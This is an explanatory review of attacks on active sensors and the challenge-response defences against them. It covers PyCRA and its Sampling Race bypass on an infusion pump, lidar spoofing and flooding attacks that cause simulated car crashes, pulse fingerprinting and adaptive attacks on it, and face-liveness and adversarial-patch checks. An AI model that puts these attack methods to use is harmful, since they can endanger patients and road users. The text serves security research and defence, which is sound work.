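A robot that walks round an object gets a new view of it, but its camera still relies on light from other sources. A lidar, radar or sonar sends out its own signal, so it can change that signal at random and check that the reflection changes to match. Security engineers call this challenge and response. When someone logs in to a computer, the server can send a fresh random number that only the right device can answer correctly. A sensor shares no secret with the wall or car it measures, so its only advantage is that an attacker doesn't know what it will send next.

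### A sensor that falls silent

Yasser Shoukry and colleagues built a defence on this principle in 2015, called PyCRA. Its challenge is silence. At random moments, the sensor briefly switches off its transmitter but keeps listening. If x(t) is 1 while the transmitter is on and 0 while it is off, then

received(t) = a · x(t) + s(t) + noise

Here, a is the strength of the real return and s(t) is the attacker's signal. During a silence the first term is zero, so anything clearly above the noise must come from another source. The sensor can therefore detect a continuously transmitting attacker at the first silence.

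An extended paper, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), reports that the method reliably detected both attacks on magnetic encoders, which measure rotation, and eavesdropping on radio-frequency ID tags. In some cases the system could also keep working during an attack.

An attacker who knows about PyCRA can't predict the silences but can listen for them and stop transmitting too. This takes time, and PyCRA depends on the sensor noticing the delay. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, pointed out that a digital sensor does not listen continuously. It measures the incoming signal at intervals, and the attacker only has to react between two measurements. With the delays given for *Sampling Race*, the sequence is:

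1. At 0 microseconds, the sensor takes a measurement and switches off its transmitter.
2. At 2.8 microseconds, the attacker has detected the change and stopped transmitting.
3. At 5 microseconds, the sensor takes its next measurement and finds silence, as it expected.

Measuring every 2.5 microseconds would catch this attacker but not one with faster electronics. Shin and colleagues also argued that more elaborate versions of PyCRA, including one that checks the signal against a statistical model, fail if the attacker can react within one sampling interval.

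They added PyCRA's check to the infrared sensor that counts drops in a medical infusion pump, then tested the attack on it. A cheap microcontroller and a few simple components were enough to bypass the check completely. Park, Son and colleagues (2016) found in *This Ain't Your Dose* that false signals to such a sensor could make a pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid.

PyCRA's random timing was sound, but the defence failed because the sensor broadcasts its challenge to everyone nearby, and an attacker can easily give the correct response, which is silence. A sensor with much finer timing leaves the attacker less time to react.

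### Random timing in lidar

A lidar works out the distance d to an object from the time t that a laser pulse takes to travel there and back, using d = c · t/2, where c is the speed of light. One nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres, so an attacker who needed 2.8 microseconds to respond to a pulse could not place a false point closer than 420 metres. Attackers avoid this delay by predicting the next pulse. Older lidars fire in a regular pattern, so an attacker who has observed the pattern can time a false echo to arrive when an echo from a nearby car would.

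Many newer lidars randomly vary the time between pulses, a feature manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. If a pulse leaves 100 nanoseconds earlier or later than the attacker predicted, the false point appears 15 metres from where the attacker wanted it.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine lidars. On the VLP-16, an older model used in most earlier research, they could inject over 6,000 false points in a shape of their choice. Earlier attacks injected about 200, and defences such as 3D-TC2 were designed for that number. A realistic car at close range needs about 2,000, so an attacker no longer has to rely on a detector mistaking a sparse cluster for a car. However, of the seven lidars on which the team measured false points, they could choose the shape only on the VLP-16.

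They then simulated how randomised timing would scatter the points of a false car. The table shows how often one detector, PointPillars, still reported a car when trained on different data. The last column is the average for five lidars with random timing.

| Training data | Predictable timing | Random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 88% | 10% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
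| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |

The versions trained on Lyft and nuScenes data can recognise a car from as few as ten points, so scattering the points hardly affects them. This sensitivity helps them detect a real car when an attack has removed most of its points, but it also cancels the protection that random timing gives against false cars.

The simulation probably exaggerates the scatter. The time between pulses on one lidar, the Livox Horizon, varied from 4.0 to 4.3 microseconds. A prediction at the midpoint is wrong by at most 0.15 microseconds, which moves a point by up to 22.5 metres according to the paper's formula, but the simulation used 45 metres. The figures for the other four lidars also appear to be doubled. Random timing may therefore protect less than the table suggests, especially on the RoboSense Helios, which varies its timing least.

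### Hiding objects by flooding the sensor

An attacker who wants to hide a real object doesn't need to predict anything. The high-frequency removal attack in the same study sends pulses more often than the lidar fires, so a false pulse reaches the receiver during almost every measurement. The lidar then records points at random distances, and the shape of the real object disappears. In one outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from the Apollo detector for over ten seconds.

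Some lidars have a further protection called pulse fingerprinting. For each measurement, they send two pulses separated by a varying gap and accept only echoes with the same gap. The next table gives the share of points that the attack removed within the range of angles it affected, and the number of crashes in ten simulated runs. In each run, a car controlled by Apollo approached another car at 40 km/h, and the attack started 18 metres away.

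| Lidar | Protection | Points removed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 78% | 10 of 10 |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 72% | 10 of 10 |
| Horizon | Random timing | 80% | – |
| L515 | Random timing | 91% | – |
| Helios | Random timing | 25% | 10 of 10 |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | 44% | – |
| XT32 | Fingerprinting | 2% | 0 of 10 |

The Helios figure reflects the sensor's unusually tall field of view. In the central part of that view, where cars appear, the attack removed about as many points as it did on other lidars. The OS1-32 uses a different wavelength from the attacker's laser, so the laser affected less than one degree of its view.

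Random timing reduced how often the detector missed the car during hiding attacks, so Sato and colleagues rate it as highly effective against them. The crash results do not support that rating, because the car with the Helios, which uses random timing, crashed as often as the one with the unprotected VLP-16. Fingerprinting prevented every crash, even when the attack started at 20 metres.

The XT32's fingerprinting was much weaker against false objects. About 100 false points still got through by chance, and in simulation, 100 points from the shape of a car were enough to fool most detectors. Limiting the attacker to 100 points reduced the success rate of appearing attacks by only about 3% on average. By contrast, removing 100 points from a real car rarely hides it.

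### When the attacker sends every answer

Fingerprinting did not protect against hiding attacks for long. At a security conference in 2025, the same group presented an adaptive attack, described by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A lidar has to tolerate small timing errors, so it accepts any pair of pulses whose gap is close enough to the right one. If the tolerance is τ and the attacker's pulses are a time T apart, the chance that a false pair passes is roughly

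min(1, τ/T)

If the tolerance is 20 nanoseconds, pulses 1,000 nanoseconds apart pass about 2% of the time, pulses 40 nanoseconds apart pass half the time, and pulses 20 nanoseconds apart always pass. Choosing the gap more randomly would not help, because a fast enough stream contains a matching pair for every gap.

The adaptive attack concentrates its pulses on the moments when the lidar scans the object to be hidden. It therefore needs only rough knowledge of the scan, not the exact time of each pulse. On three commercial lidars with fingerprinting, including the XT32, it removed over 96% of points within an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

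The team also attacked a moving car from the roadside, starting 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the older flooding attack worked at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which the team took as its braking distance. The adaptive attack on a fingerprinting lidar worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. If it failed from that point on, the car would have about 1.2 seconds to detect the obstacle before it had to brake. In a separate test, a car driven by Autoware software crashed into a mock vehicle. Unlike the simulations, these tests included aiming at a moving sensor, although the team assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height.

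A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match, but eye-safety rules limit the laser's total power. If a lidar divides that power among N pulses, its range falls by a factor of about √N, so four pulses would halve the range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose keeping two pulses and varying their relative strength as well as the gap. The lidar accepts a pair only if

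|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ τ and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ ε

The ratio of the echoes is a good choice because distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses equally, leaving it unchanged. In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the defence raised the share of measurements that succeeded under the flooding attack from zero to 73%, enough to make the pedestrian visible again.

That figure is preliminary. The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards, because the prototype did not yet send random pairs and check them as they arrived. They tested only the older flooding attack, although an adaptive attacker could vary the strength of the false pulses too. They acknowledge that the defence does not cover attackers who relay the lidar's own pulses, since the relayed pulses would have the right gap and could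 have the right ratio.

The remaining 27% of measurements show a limit of any such check. Rejecting a false pulse does not recover the real echo if the attack has drowned it out. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that lidars with existing protections can still miss pedestrians, because a jammed set of points is close to random noise. It proposes reconstructing the scene from the full received signal, before the lidar reduces it to points. A system that can't recover the scene may still detect the attack and slow down because, as Sato and colleagues observe, such randomly scattered points rarely occur in normal driving.

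Attackers can also alter lidar output without using light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did so with electromagnetic interference, which a check designed for laser pulses may not catch. A different kind of sensor can help. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false lidar points to make a vehicle misjudge its position, then detected the attack by comparing that position with one calculated from inertial sensors. Laser pulses do not affect inertial sensors, so the two estimates diverge during an attack.

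### Lighting a face with random colours

Face-recognition systems have a similar problem when someone holds up a photograph or plays a video of the real user. Di Tang and colleagues addressed it in 2018 with Face Flashing, which uses the phone or computer screen as the light source. The screen flashes a random sequence of colours and patterns while the camera records the face. The system checks whether the reflections match the sequence, whether they arrive in time, and whether they vary across the picture as they would on a three-dimensional face.

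A recorded video fails because it shows reflections of the wrong colours. An attacker could compute the right reflections and display them on a second screen, but this takes time, and a flat screen does not reflect light the way a face does. Tang and colleagues reported 98.8% accuracy overall and 97.3% in the worst conditions they tested.

A mask is harder to detect because it has the shape of a face and reflects every flash immediately. It passes the timing check, so only differences between its material and real skin can reveal it. An attacker who feeds synthetic video directly into the software needs no physical face or mask. At 30 frames a second, the attacker has 33 milliseconds to compute each frame, and on a video call, variations in network delay can hide a lag of that size. The timing check is therefore much stronger on a phone that can verify its own camera than on a call from an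 unknown computer.

Face-swapping software makes the check harder still. The attacker can sit in front of the screen while the software replaces their features with the victim's. The light on the attacker's face changes at the right moments, so software that preserves the lighting of the original video will reproduce the response without predicting it. Face Flashing's results predate today's real-time face swapping, so they do not measure protection against it.

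### Why a printed patch passes

Like a mask, a printed adversarial patch is a real surface that reflects every flash. A simple model of a camera image shows which attacks a flash of light can expose:

image = ρ · (A + F) + E

Here, ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects at each point, A is the light from other sources, F is the system's own light, and E is any light the surface gives off. If the system takes one picture with its light on and one with it off, subtracting the second from the first leaves only ρ · F.

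A projected pattern is part of A and a picture on a monitor is part of E, so both disappear from the difference. This test could in principle expose the projector attacks by Muller and colleagues and the monitor that Man and colleagues mounted on a truck. A printed pattern is part of ρ, so it remains in the difference and may well fool a detector that it fools in daylight. Even for projectors and monitors, the test needs a light strong enough to show up in sunlight and two pictures taken close enough together that nothing moves between them. The principle has some support, since Muller and colleagues' projector did not fool a lidar, which supplies its own light.

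Changing the wavelength is more promising against printed attacks. Coloured inks often let near-infrared light through, while black ink containing carbon absorbs it. A colourful patch may therefore look like blank paper to an infrared camera, and a detector using that camera may recognise the object underneath. But ordinary posters would change in the same way, so the change alone does not reveal an attack. An attacker who expects the check can choose inks that work at both wavelengths. Infrared images also lack information the system may need, such as the colour of a sign.

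Changing the focus can show whether a scene has depth, which would distinguish a poster of a pedestrian from a real one at close range, but not a patched stop sign from a clean one, because both are flat. The method is also of little use to a car, because a camera with a typical short lens of 6 millimetres at f/2 and pixels 3 micrometres wide can have everything beyond about 3 metres in focus at once. Deliberately blurring the picture would remove fine patterns, but an attacker can use EOT to design a coarse pattern that survives blur.

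Touch does not depend on appearance. A robot that reaches for a printed picture of a mug will feel a flat surface. If it grips the patterned mustard bottle from Lee and colleagues' attack, the shape and weight can show that it is not holding a soup can, even if its vision system classifies the bottle as one. However, a robot cannot read a speed limit by touch, and it has to reach an object before it can feel it. By then, Lee and colleagues' attack would already have succeeded.
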